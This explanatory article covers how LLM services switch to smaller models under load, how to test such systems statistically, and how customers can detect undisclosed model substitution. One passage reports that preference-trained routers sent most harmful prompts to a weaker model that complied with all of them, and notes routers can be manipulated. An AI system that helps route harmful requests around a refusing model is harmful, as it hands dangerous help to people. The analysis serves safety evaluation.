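The larger model generated only 11% to 15% of the tokens, but it still had to process the rest to keep its cache up to date. The speed tests ran one request at a time, so, as with speculative decoding, the speedup may be much smaller during a surge.

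The study also tested routers that sent each whole request to either the 1.5-billion- or the 32-billion-parameter model. When these routers used an average of about 14 billion parameters per token, they scored 29% to 31%, while the 14-billion-parameter model alone scored 43%. An operator whose smaller model is very weak may therefore gain more from replacing that model with a better one than from improving the router.

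### Uniform or targeted switching

Risvik and colleagues prefer uniform switching for HiLO because it is predictable. Sanabria proves that in his model, targeted routing is always at least as good, because an operator who can treat requests differently can also treat them all alike.

Suppose half of an insurer's requests are like the easy one above and half are like the hard one. The large model answers 98% of the easy requests and 85% of the hard ones correctly, while the smaller model answers 95% and 60%. If half the requests have to move to the smaller model, choosing them at random gives an overall accuracy of 84.5%. Moving only the easy requests gives 90%, and moving only the hard ones gives 79%, so a router that misjudges difficulty can give lower accuracy than choosing at random.

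Moving easy requests to the smaller model also frees more capacity than moving hard ones, because fewer users retry. If 80% of users retry after a wrong answer, moving an easy request saves 3.9 seconds of slot time, and moving a hard one saves 2.5. Moving the hard request also loses about 13 times as much quality for each second saved.

Sanabria's proof can't show that a particular router predicts difficulty well enough to get this benefit. Uniform switching is also easier to test, since every request in a given state goes to the same model. For serious decisions, an operator could combine the two approaches by using a fixed list of the kinds of request that may switch. Questions about the status of a claim could go to the smaller model under load, while decisions on coverage would stay with the large model. The operator can then test the smaller model on the kinds of request it will receive.

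### Who gets the weaker service

An operator can also target customers instead of requests. In Sanabria's model, the cost of a bad answer includes the profit the company loses if a dissatisfied customer leaves:

expected loss = *Md*(1 − *ρ*)*pℓ*

As before, *d* is the share of answers that fail the user, *ρ* is the chance that a dissatisfied user retries, and *M* = 1/(1 − *dρ*) is the average number of attempts. The new terms are *p*, the chance that someone who gives up leaves for good, and *ℓ*, the profit the company would otherwise have made from that customer.

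Moving the hard request to the smaller model, with *ρ* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.1, raises the chance of losing the customer from 0.34% to 1.18%. The expected cost to the insurer is about $17 if the customer is worth $2,000 in future profit, and about $1.70 if the customer is worth $200. A router that minimised this cost would move the second customer's request first, even if both customers had the same claim and the same chance of a wrong decision.

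The formula leaves out the harm to the customer. Someone who can't easily change insurer has a low *p*, so giving them bad answers costs the company little. Someone who doesn't notice a wrong answer isn't dissatisfied, so they add nothing to *d*. An operator who uses such weights for serious decisions would therefore tend to give the weaker model to the people least able to protect themselves.

Sanabria quotes a 2026 job advertisement in which Anthropic describes its allocation of computing power as "only loosely tied" to outcomes such as retention and lifetime value. This shows that a major provider is interested in how computing power relates to these outcomes, but the advertisement doesn't mention giving less valuable customers a smaller model.

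Even if a router ignores who the customer is and switches the same share of requests in every language, quality can fall more in some languages than in others. The evidence is indirect, but the distilled and pruned models described earlier lost more in other languages than in English. If a service moves 40% of both English and Korean requests, and the smaller model scores 3 points lower in English and 10 points lower in Korean, the average loss is 1.2 points across all English requests and 4 points across all Korean requests.

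A router may add to the problem if its training data contains few prompts in a language, because it would then base its predictions on poorly matching prompts. When Da and Kalyvianaki left out either of two sources of training prompts, overall quality changed by at most 0.006, but quality for a small group could still be much worse. To check, an operator can record the share of requests moved to the smaller model for each language and customer group, and measure how much quality drops for each.

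### Routers and harmful prompts

In 2025, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested three routers trained on people's preferences between models' answers. The routers chose between GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, a much weaker and unrelated model. These are the shares of prompts they sent to GPT-4o:

| Router | Simple arithmetic | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 4% |
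| BERT classifier | 98% | 8% |
| Language-model classifier | 100% | 48% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |

Two of the three routers sent nearly all the harmful prompts to the weaker model, Mistral 7B, while the third did about as well as chance. All three sent arithmetic to GPT-4o that Mistral could have handled, which suggests they had learned to recognise subjects instead of difficulty. Mistral complied with every harmful prompt, whereas GPT-4o refused all those that were plainly worded. If the first router sent 96% of 50 plainly worded harmful prompts to Mistral, 48 would get harmful help, compared with none if GPT-4o answered them all.

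The test had only 50 harmful prompts and used models that are now old. The danger also depends on how well the weaker model refuses. A commercial router from Amazon sent 69% of the same prompts to the stronger of two Llama models, and another sent 10% to the stronger of two Anthropic models. These figures don't show how many prompts succeeded.

A plausible explanation is that preference data mostly records which answer people found more useful, so a router learns little from it about which model refuses safely. Da and Kalyvianaki's training data includes harmful prompts for which the correct answer is a refusal, so their router can learn which models refuse. Under load, a router that treats harmful prompts as easy would move them to the smaller model first. People can also manipulate routers, so an operator should not rely on one in place of a separate safety classifier.

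## Testing the system and setting limits where errors are costly

Testing a smaller model on its own shows how good its answers are. The quality of the service during a surge also depends on how many requests switch, which ones, and what happens at the moment of the switch. An operator can test the whole system in five steps:

1. List the service states, with the models and settings that each one uses.
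2. For each kind of decision, fix the largest loss of quality that would be acceptable.
3. Run the large model and its substitutes on the same items.
4. Replay realistic surges and grade the answers the system gives during them.
5. Test the changes from one state to another, and the return to normal.

### Service states and margins

An insurer's list of states might look like this:

| State | Questions about a claim's status | Summaries of claim files | Decisions on coverage |
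|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Large model | Large model | Large model |
| Busy | Smaller model | Large model | Large model |
| Very busy | Smaller model | Smaller model | Large model, with a queue |
| Overloaded | Smaller model | Declined until later | Staff |

The list should also fix the numerical precision, reasoning effort, instructions, tools and filters in each state, because any of these can change the answers. A short list keeps testing manageable, whereas a controller that could freely combine four settings with three levels each would have 81 combinations to test. This is why Bing's engineers validate HiLO's states in advance.

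The largest acceptable loss for each kind of decision is its non-inferiority margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends deriving it from a practical requirement, such as a service agreement, instead of choosing a round number. Medical researchers have long used such margins to test whether a new treatment is nearly as good as an existing one. An older European Medicines Agency guideline requires the margin to be justified for each clinical context, because no single rule fits them all. An insurer's margins likewise need a justification for each kind of decision.

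One way to derive a margin is from costs:

margin = value of a prompt answer / cost of an error

If a wrong decision on coverage costs 10,000 units and a prompt answer is worth 100 units more than a late one, switching to the smaller model is worthwhile only if it raises the error rate by less than one percentage point. If a wrong answer about a claim's status costs 500 units and a prompt answer is worth 15 units more, the limit is three percentage points.

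Operators should compare every substitute with the large model, even when it replaces an earlier substitute. If each substitute is compared only with the previous one, and passes if it scores less than 2 points lower, the score could fall by nearly 6 points over three replacements without any of them failing a test.

### How many items a test needs

A smaller model passes if the data rule out a loss as large as the margin. For right-or-wrong answers from both models on the same items, the number of items needed is roughly

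*n* = (*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ)² × *π* / Δ²

Here Δ is the margin and *π* is the share of discordant items (the flips described earlier). With *z*ₐ set to 1.645, a model that is worse by the full margin has at most a 5% chance of passing. With *z*ᵦ set to 0.842, a model exactly as good as the large one has an 80% chance of passing, which is the test's power. For a 2-point margin and 10% discordant items, *n* = 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.0004, or about 1,550.

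The number rises quickly when the assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Items needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,550 |
| 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a model | 1,960 |
| 20% discordant items | 3,090 |
| 1-point margin | 6,180 |
| Smaller model really is 1 point worse | 6,180 |

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses the stricter 2.5%. Other formulas give somewhat different results. One in *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, a dental study protocol, adds the margin to the discordant share, which would raise the 1,550 to about 1,850.

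The smaller model would not pass based on the earlier test of 1,000 insurance questions, with 60 losses and 40 gains. The observed loss is 2 points and the standard error is 1 point, so the true loss could plausibly be as large as 2 + 1.645 × 1 = 3.6 points. The model would pass only if the margin were above that.

Published tests have also been too small. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested 4-bit versions of programming models on 542 tasks with a 3-point margin. After a correction for testing several model sizes, the 3-billion-parameter model clearly passed, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models had a *p* of 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. If the original and 4-bit versions had different outcomes on 10% of tasks, a test with a 3-point margin would need about 690 tasks.

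The formula assumes independent items, but errors on five questions about the same claim file tend to occur together. If the differences between the models on those questions have a correlation of 0.2, each group of five provides as much information as about 2.8 independent questions, and the test needs about 2,800 questions instead of 1,550. Ignoring this grouping makes results look more certain than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for grouped data.

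An operator with several kinds of decision also has to consider how the tests combine. If five kinds must all pass before the state goes into use, the chance of wrongly approving it stays at 5% or less. But a smaller model that is as good as the larger one on all five would pass every test only about a third of the time (0.8⁵), assuming independent tests. Larger samples solve this problem. If the operator instead approves each kind separately, and the smaller model is worse by exactly the margin on all five, the chance of wrongly approving at least one is 23%. Setting a stricter error limit for each test solves this.

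### Tests that are too easy

Poorly chosen test items make a real difference between models harder to find. In a non-inferiority test, unlike an ordinary test for a difference, this helps a bad model pass. The European Medicines Agency's draft calls the ability to detect real differences assay sensitivity, and describes a trial that includes a placebo as the best way to check it. An evaluator of language models can do something similar by including a model known to be worse, since the test is too easy if that model also passes.

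Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, used such controls for written answers, which have no simple right-or-wrong score. He had Claude Sonnet 5 rate answers from 1 to 7 and fixed a margin of 0.3 points in advance. He ran the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on each of 220 prompts and compared the optimized versions with the average of the two runs. Ratings of the two runs differed by only 0.05 points on average, so the rating method had no detectable bias. Two versions known to be worse, which skipped nearly half the layers, scored 1.07 and 1.67 points lower, so the method could detect damage.

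A 4-bit version was equivalent to the original within the margin. A 3-bit version scored 0.70 points lower overall and 1.11 points lower on harder problems, but only 0.09 points lower on simple arithmetic, where the original already got the top rating on every question. An operator who tested only arithmetic would have approved the 3-bit version. The same 3-bit method lowered a Llama model's overall score by 1.84 points, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another. Kaplan didn't test distilled models, but his method would work for them.

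Most of the noise in the scores came from the models rather than the judge. Rating the same text twice changed the score by about a quarter of a point, while a new answer from the same model to the same prompt changed it by nearly a full point. Adding prompts therefore improves precision more than using a better judge. With 220 prompts, Kaplan could measure a difference to within 0.11 points, and he estimates that narrowing this to 0.05 would take about 1,100 prompts.

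### Average error and error at the peak

Even a well-designed test of the two models leaves open how often users get each one. Suppose the large model is wrong 2% of the time and the smaller one 5%. One sixth of the year's requests arrive at peak times, when 60% of requests switch:

| | Share of requests | Share switched | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the peak | 5/6 | 0% | 2.0% |
| At the peak | 1/6 | 60% | 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.8% |
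| Whole year | All | 10% | 5/6 × 2% + 1/6 × 3.8% = 2.3% |

The load-weighted error for the year is 2.3%. As in the example in the first section, this average hides most of the rise in errors at the peak.

The yearly figure is also wrong for any group of requests that is more or less likely than average to arrive at the peak. If half of the urgent requests arrive at the peak, their error rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 3.8% = 2.9%. Switching therefore raises the error rate by 15% overall but by 45% for urgent requests.

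Keeping urgent requests on the large model would keep their error rate at 2%, but the operator would have to switch more of the other requests. If urgent requests are a tenth of all traffic, they make up 30% of requests at the peak. Switching the same total would then mean switching 86% of the rest, which would raise their error rate at the peak to about 4.6%. That may be the right choice if errors on those requests do little harm. Because the peak error rate depends on which requests are switched, each kind of request needs its own limit on errors at the peak, as well as any yearly limit.

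### Replaying a surge

These calculations rely on both models performing as well at peak load as in a quiet test, which only a surge test can check. To run one, the operator records real traffic, including each message's arrival time and conversation, then replays it against a copy of the service at a higher load.

Adding different conversations from other days to the recording is a better way to double the load than speeding it up or repeating it. Playing it at double speed is simplest, but this halves the pauses between a user's messages, so caches expire or fill up differently than they would in a real surge. Repeating the same conversations is also misleading, because a server can reuse the cache of a prompt it has already processed.

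A load test must send requests on schedule even when the service falls behind. If it waits for each answer before sending the next request, it slows down with the service, and much of the simulated surge disappears. The test should also simulate users who retry after a bad answer, since retries can use up the capacity that the smaller model adds.

Testing longer conversations requires simulated users, because recorded user replies respond to the large model's questions and the smaller model's questions may be different. Another language model can play the user, given a list of the facts of the case. Evaluators can check whether it behaves realistically by comparing it with users in a sample of real conversations.

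To measure quality, the operator mixes in items with known answers and grades both the responses and their timing. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) defines success as completing a task within a fixed budget and deadline, and a non-inferiority test can use this definition to compare whole systems. The operator should still count late and wrong answers separately, because their consequences differ.

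The replays should cover more than one kind of overload. A sudden doubling of ordinary traffic tests how quickly the system switches, while a storm also changes what customers ask about. A datacentre failure removes capacity without raising demand. A second surge during recovery from the first tests whether the system can switch again while the large model is still reprocessing conversations.

Each change of state then needs tests of its own:

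| Event | What the operator checks |
|---|---|
| Switch in the middle of a conversation | Whether the smaller model keeps to earlier facts, promises and restrictions |
| Switch during a tool call | Whether a payment goes out exactly once |
| Load that stays near the switching level | How often the service changes state |
| Controller failure | Whether each service still protects itself |
| End of the surge | How long the queue, response times and answers take to return to normal |

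The recovery test has to continue well beyond the surge, because a server can stay slow long after the extra load has gone, as it did in Huang and Liu's experiments.

A few successful replays are weak evidence that a system recovers reliably. If it recovers in all of 12 independent replays, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence takes 59 replays without a failure. Full-scale replays are expensive, so an operator might run most of them on a small copy of the service and a few at full size.

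### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

A margin limits how much worse the smaller model is on average. In a cascade, the operator can also limit how many of the smaller model's wrong answers reach users by accepting only answers with high enough confidence. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for choosing this confidence threshold.

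The insurer first defines a loss. Here it is 1 when the system accepts a wrong answer from the smaller model, and 0 otherwise. Then it sets a limit *α* on the expected loss, say 2% of all requests. The smaller model answers *n* = 1,000 questions with known answers, and the insurer records its confidence in each. For every possible threshold, the insurer counts the wrong answers that the system would have accepted. It uses the lowest threshold that satisfies

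*n*/(*n* + 1) × average loss + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

*B* is the largest possible loss, which is 1 here, so the left side is simply (wrong answers accepted + 1) / 1,001:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Left side | Within 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 120 | 12.1% | No |
| 80% | 800 | 48 | 4.9% | No |
| 90% | 620 | 19 | 2.0% | Yes |
| 95% | 450 | 9 | 1.0% | Yes |

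The insurer sets the threshold at 90%, which sends 38% of requests to the large model. The extra 1 counts the next request as an error, to allow for the limited number of test questions. It also sets a minimum size for the test, because with 1,000 questions no threshold could meet a limit below 1/1,001, even with no errors.

The method doesn't require accurate confidence scores, but it accepts fewer answers when they are poor. It requires exchangeability, meaning that the test questions and the next request were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds if they are all random draws from the same traffic.

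### What the guarantee covers

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss on the next request is at most *α*. This bound applies to the average over all requests, including those the smaller model passes on. In the example, the smaller model's wrong answers make up 1.9% of all requests but 3.1% of the 620 it answers. The method gives no guarantee for a particular decision or customer.

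The guarantee is also an average over the test sets the insurer might have drawn. An unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low, so the observed error rate can exceed the limit without contradicting the proof (*Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, 2026). Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of a gut polyp that an image model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%.

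An insurer that wants 95% confidence in its own threshold needs a stricter test. If it fixes the threshold in advance, it could allow at most 12 wrong answers in 1,000, instead of 19.

The guarantee also requires that the loss never rise as the threshold gets stricter. Errors from the smaller model meet this condition, since a stricter threshold accepts fewer of its answers. Errors from the whole system can rise, however, because a stricter threshold may pass on questions that the smaller model got right and the large model gets wrong. There were 40 such questions in the earlier insurance test. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the loss can rise, the guarantee can fail by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some of these cases, where the chosen threshold depends little on any single test item.

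Passing a request to the large model helps only if that model gets it right. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which small decision models and larger language models tended to fail on the same items. In the insurance test, the large model also got half of the smaller model's 120 errors wrong.

### Cascades with several stages

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to cascades of several models. At most one stage accepts each request, so the system's total of accepted wrong answers is the sum of those accepted at each stage. This lets the operator divide the limit *α* among the stages.

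They choose each stage's share of the limit and the confidence thresholds on one set of questions, then use another set to pick the combination with the lowest cost relative to accuracy. Then they check each stage on fresh questions. A stage passes if (wrong answers accepted + 1) / (questions + 1) is no more than its share of the limit. The cascade is used only if every stage passes; otherwise, a fallback chosen in advance takes over.

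Sun and colleagues tested a cascade of Llama 3.2 3B, GLM-4 9B and Qwen3 14B. These models come from different companies, so the results are not about distillation. These are the results with *α* at 45%, on 300 test questions from each benchmark, with cost relative to a simple router:

| Benchmark | Cascade: accuracy | Cascade: cost | GLM-4 alone: accuracy | GLM-4 alone: cost | Qwen3 alone: accuracy | Qwen3 alone: cost |
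|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3% | 1.29 | 85.0% | 1.10 | 88.3% | 3.14 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 75.3% | 1.11 | 86.7% | 1.05 | 91.7% | 3.00 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 65.0% | 1.11 | 69.3% | 1.07 | 75.0% | 3.06 |

The middle model alone was both more accurate and cheaper than the certified cascade on all three benchmarks, so the cascade isn't a good choice even though its guarantee is valid. A limit of 45% is also far too loose for an insurer. The lowest limits at which the cascade passed were 35% on MMLU, 30% on GSM8K and 40% on HellaSwag.

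Dividing the limit among the stages helps to locate a problem, but it can also reject a system that meets the overall limit. With *α* at 25% on GSM8K, the stages' errors added up to about 18%, but the last stage, at 3.12%, had one error too many to stay within its 3.07% share.

Answers from the fallback count as zero loss, however wrong they are. So does the most confident answer, which the cascade returns when every stage rejects a request. An operator could therefore meet the limit by sending everything to a poor fallback. This hardly mattered in these tests, because at most 1% of requests ended that way. But a service where errors have serious consequences would have to measure the errors in every answer it delivers, which Sun and colleagues name as future work.

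The MMLU results also suggest that the certification questions and the test questions differed. The three stages' errors added up to about 41% on the certification questions but only 17% on the test questions, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Here the test questions were easier, but if they had been harder by as much, the guarantee could not have been relied on.

### When a surge changes the mix of requests

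A surge can cause the same mismatch. Suppose the insurer's 1,000 test questions included 900 routine ones and 100 about disputed storm claims. At the chosen threshold, the system accepts wrong answers to 9 of the routine questions (1%) and 10 of the storm questions (10%), which gives the 1.9% above. If half of all requests after a storm concern disputed storm claims, the error rate rises to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%, nearly three times the limit, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

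*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows that under such shifts the expected loss is at most *α* plus the total variation between the old and new requests. Here the storm questions rise from 10% to 50% of requests, so the total variation is 0.4 and the bound is 42%, which is correct but too loose to be useful.

An operator who expects the mix of requests to change can reweight the test questions. Angelopoulos and colleagues multiply each loss by the new share of that kind of request divided by its old share. Storm questions would get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and routine ones 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, which leads to a stricter threshold. This works only if the new storm claims resemble the earlier ones. The operator could also set a separate threshold for each kind of request, without having to predict the mix. But with only 100 storm questions, a 2% limit would allow just one wrong answer, so the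 insurer would need to collect more before the storm season.

In experiments, configurations have exceeded their limits more often when the mix of examples changed. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) increased the number of high-risk examples up to threefold, and the share of configurations that exceeded their limit rose from 8% to 56%. An adaptive method, which adjusts its threshold as it goes, kept this share below 12%. With the threshold set on one dataset and used on another, both methods exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 runs.

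The adaptive method did much worse in *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), which deliberately put the examples in a difficult order. Twelve of its 16 test settings used MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and four used school maths. The adaptive method exceeded its limit in 15 settings and ordinary conformal risk control in four. The paper's own method never exceeded its limit, but in nine settings both it and ordinary conformal risk control declined to answer anything. Adaptive methods also need prompt feedback on which answers were wrong, which is a problem for an insurer because a customer may take months to dispute a claim.

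The operator should not rely on the guarantee during a surge with an unfamiliar mix of requests. For example, a fixed rule could keep storm claims on the large model or send them to staff whenever they exceed twice their usual share.

### Switching, waiting, declining or passing to a person

Once a smaller model has passed its tests for a kind of decision, the operator can compare the options by their expected cost:

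expected cost = chance of an error × cost of an error + cost of the delay + cost of staff time

If an error costs 10,000 units, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 5% costs an average of 0.03 × 10,000 = 300 units per request. Switching to the smaller model is then better than waiting only if the wait would cost more than 300 units, which for a ten-minute wait is more than 30 units a minute.

The answer depends on the request. In a medical triage service, for example, patients describe their symptoms and a model decides how soon they need care. Using invented figures, an error on a possible emergency costs 10,000 units and each minute of delay costs 50. For a routine question, an error costs 500 units and each minute of delay costs 1. A nurse is wrong 1% of the time and costs 60 units per request.

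| Option | Possible emergency | Routine question |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model now (5% error) | 500 | 25 |
| Large model after 10 minutes (2% error) | 200 + 500 = 700 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Nurse after 5 minutes (1% error) | 100 + 250 + 60 = 410 | 5 + 5 + 60 = 70 |
| Decline and refer elsewhere | 800 | 40 |

The possible emergency should go to the nurse, and the routine question can wait for the large model. As the surge grows, the smaller model becomes the better option for possible emergencies once the nurse's queue exceeds about 7 minutes, and for routine questions once the large model's queue exceeds 15 minutes. Declining to answer is worse than using the smaller model in this example, but it becomes the right choice when the smaller model has failed its test or nobody has tested it on that kind of request, since its error rate is then too high or unknown.

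The waits in the table can be changed. If possible emergencies go to the front of the large model's queue and get an answer at once, their expected cost falls to 200, lower than with any other option. Reordering the queue can be better than switching models, as with Goel and colleagues' scheduler.

This requires knowing which messages are urgent, which is what the model is supposed to decide. A simple check beforehand can help, such as asking every patient about chest pain and trouble breathing. The check should err towards treating messages as urgent, since moving a non-urgent message to the front of the queue does little harm.

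The type of error matters as well as the number. Suppose a missed emergency costs 10,000 units and sending a patient to hospital needlessly costs 300. If the large model misses 2% of patients as emergencies and makes no other errors, its errors cost 200 units per request. A smaller model that misses 1% and sends another 4% to hospital needlessly makes more than twice as many errors, but they cost only 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.04 × 300 = 112 units per request. Conversely, a smaller model that makes the same number of errors as a large one could be unacceptable if more of them are missed emergencies.

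A system can use a threshold to select which requests go to a person. In *Conformal Arbitrage*, Overman and Bayati (2025) measured how far a cheap model's preferred option scores above the next best. If the lead is large enough, the system uses that option. Otherwise, a stronger model or a human expert chooses among the options with close scores. Conformal risk control sets the required lead using a few hundred logged examples. The experiments used models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. The method's guarantee is relative to the scores of the stronger model or expert, so it doesn't protect against their mistakes.

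Staff can also become overloaded. In the insurance example, 38% of requests are doubtful at the 90% threshold. At 12 requests a second, staff would have to handle more than four a second. The operator has to include staff in the surge test, and their error rate may rise when they are tired or rushed.

None of these studies tested a triage service or a bank that switches models under load. The medical evidence comes from exam questions and images, and is little help in estimating how much a delayed answer harms a patient. A clinic or bank would need to estimate how much harm its own errors and delays cause, then check whether the best option changes when it doubles or halves those estimates. If it does, the people responsible for the patients or customers should make the choice rather than leave it to a formula. The operator should also rule out some options before calculating anything, such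 as letting a smaller model make decisions that are hard to reverse.

### Reporting benchmark scores when another model can step in

A benchmark score is normally published under one model's name, which is misleading if another model answered some of the questions. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has settings for switches triggered by Claude's safety checks (described in the first section), not by load. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that the setting `fallback_models` allows these switches during a test. Inspect records which model produced each answer and counts the fallbacks for each test item.

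Without a fallback, a refusal usually scores zero, which looks the same as a failed attempt. The setting `fail_on_refusal` marks it as an error instead. By default, the first such error stops the whole evaluation, so the evaluator also has to configure Inspect to continue after errors.

These choices can change the score considerably. Imagine a test with 200 tasks, of which the named model solves 150, fails 30 and declines 20. The fallback model solves 8 of those 20:

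| What the evaluator reports | Score |
|---|---|
| Named model, with refusals as failures | 150/200 = 75% |
| Named model, without the refused tasks | 150/180 = 83% |
| System with fallback | 158/200 = 79% |

The 79% is the best guide to what a user would get, but it partly reflects the fallback model's answers. The 83% leaves out the tasks that the named model declined, which may differ from the rest. A good report would therefore give the system's score, the named model's score without a fallback, and the number of tasks on which the fallback model was used. In tasks with many steps, both models may contribute to one answer, so these tasks need a separate count.

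The same test script can measure a system with a fallback in one place and a single model in another, because Inspect's fallback setting works only through Anthropic's own interface. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and for requests sent in batches, Inspect gives a warning and ignores the setting.

For load-triggered switching, evaluators have to test each service state as a separate configuration. For each state, they should publish the error and the share of requests each model answers, along with the surge test results. Customers can then calculate the error for their own traffic. In the earlier example, a customer who sends a third of their requests at the peak would have an overall error of 2.6%, compared with 2.3% for a customer who sends a sixth.

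## Detecting an undisclosed switch from outside

A customer who suspects that a provider switches models at busy times can usually see only the text of the answers. Model substitution means serving a different model from the one named to the customer. It can save the provider money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can also happen because the named model is overloaded. Researchers have mostly tested detection methods on substitutes they chose themselves, such as smaller models from the same family, older releases, unrelated models and quantized copies, rather than on a provider known to switch under load.

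### Honest providers, false alarms and power

An auditor starts from the null hypothesis that the provider is honest. In Cai and colleagues' version, this means that for every prompt *x*, the service gives each possible answer *y* with the same probability as the claimed model:

*P*(served)(*y* | *x*) = *P*(claimed)(*y* | *x*)

The auditor rejects the hypothesis that the provider is serving the claimed model if the answers differ from that model's by more than chance would explain. The false-alarm rate is the probability of flagging an honest provider, and power is the probability of flagging one that has substituted another model. Suppose 10 of 100 services substitute, and a test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. On average, it would flag 8 of the 10 and 4 or 5 of the 90 honest services, so more than a third of the flagged services would be honest.

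Honest providers also differ in the temperature they set (how randomly the model picks its tokens) and in whether they penalise repeated words or add instructions to every prompt, and they often don't document these choices. Even with random choice switched off, answers can vary with hardware and software. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the same two models, the outputs never matched exactly.

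A substitute may also answer only some requests. If it answers a share *ε*, the customer receives a mixture:

*P*(served) = (1 − *ε*) *P*(claimed) + *ε* *P*(substitute)

At 5% substitution, about 190 of 200 answers come from the claimed model, and no single answer proves anything.

### Quantized copies are hard to catch

Cai and colleagues tried several existing tests, including one that trains a classifier to recognise which model wrote a text. In earlier work, such classifiers distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80%. When Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish a model from its 8-bit copy this way, accuracy was 49% to 52%, no better than guessing.

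Asking the model its name often revealed the model family, but its answers about its size or precision were right less than 5% of the time. A provider can also instruct the model to give another name. Benchmark scores were no more help in detecting quantization. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. A large drop would be noticeable, but the provider could attribute it to an undisclosed temperature setting.

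Model equality testing compares a sample of the service's answers with a sample from the claimed model. With smaller models, it detected the switch less than 20% of the time, even when an 8-bit copy produced every answer. The detection rate was higher for larger models, but it fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, when the copy answered only 20% of requests.

The strongest software test compares the log probabilities that the provider's model assigns to its tokens with those from a copy of the claimed model. It can reveal quantization, but only if the auditor has such a copy and the provider returns the log probabilities.

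### Scoring answers under the claimed model

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), of TokenRhythm Technologies, designed *API-TAIL* to allow for honest differences in settings and still catch partial substitution. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute adds individual answers that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. The test has five steps:

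1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. The auditor runs the claimed model over each answer and scores how surprising the answer is.
3. The auditor finds the single temperature, between 0.30 and 1.80, that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to zero. This absorbs most of the shift caused by honest settings.
4. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3.
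5. If the count exceeds a threshold, the auditor flags the service.

A token's surprisal is −ln of its probability. At each position *t*, *s* is the surprisal of the token in the answer, *H* is the average surprisal the model would predict there, and *σ*² is its variance. The score for the whole answer is

*z* = Σ(*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) / √(Σ*σₜ*²)

Suppose the claimed model's predicted total surprisal for an answer is 50, with a standard deviation of 10. An answer with a total of 54 scores 0.4, which is ordinary, while one with a total of 85 scores 3.5, so the auditor counts it.

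To set the threshold, the auditor generates answers with the claimed model under 16 to 19 honest configurations, which vary the temperature, penalties, instructions and precision. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that 95% of simulated honest audits do not exceed. The threshold is the highest of these counts, and in the tests it ranged from 5 to 8 answers out of 200. If a substitute wrote 20 of the 200 answers and the threshold were 5, about 6 of those 20 would have to stand out for the audit to detect the switch.

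Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. They judged these endpoints honest based on documentation and a short check of the temperature setting, so they could not rule out a hidden substitute among them. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 6.9%.

To measure power, they mixed real answers from substitutes with answers they generated from the claimed model. These are the results for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests:

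| Substitute | Short answers, 10% switched | Long answers, 5% switched | Long answers, 10% switched | Long answers, 25% switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another family) | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller sibling) | 83% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release, independent provider) | 33% | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release, developer's own platform) | 42% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

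In 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length, power at 10% substitution was at least 69%. In the last row of the table, doubling the number of requests from 200 to 400 made no difference on long answers.

None of the substitutes was a student distilled from the claimed model, and such a student may be harder to detect than a sibling. Training on the reverse divergence trains a student to avoid answers to which its teacher assigns low probability. API-TAIL counts those answers, so it could find few of them in a well-trained student's output.

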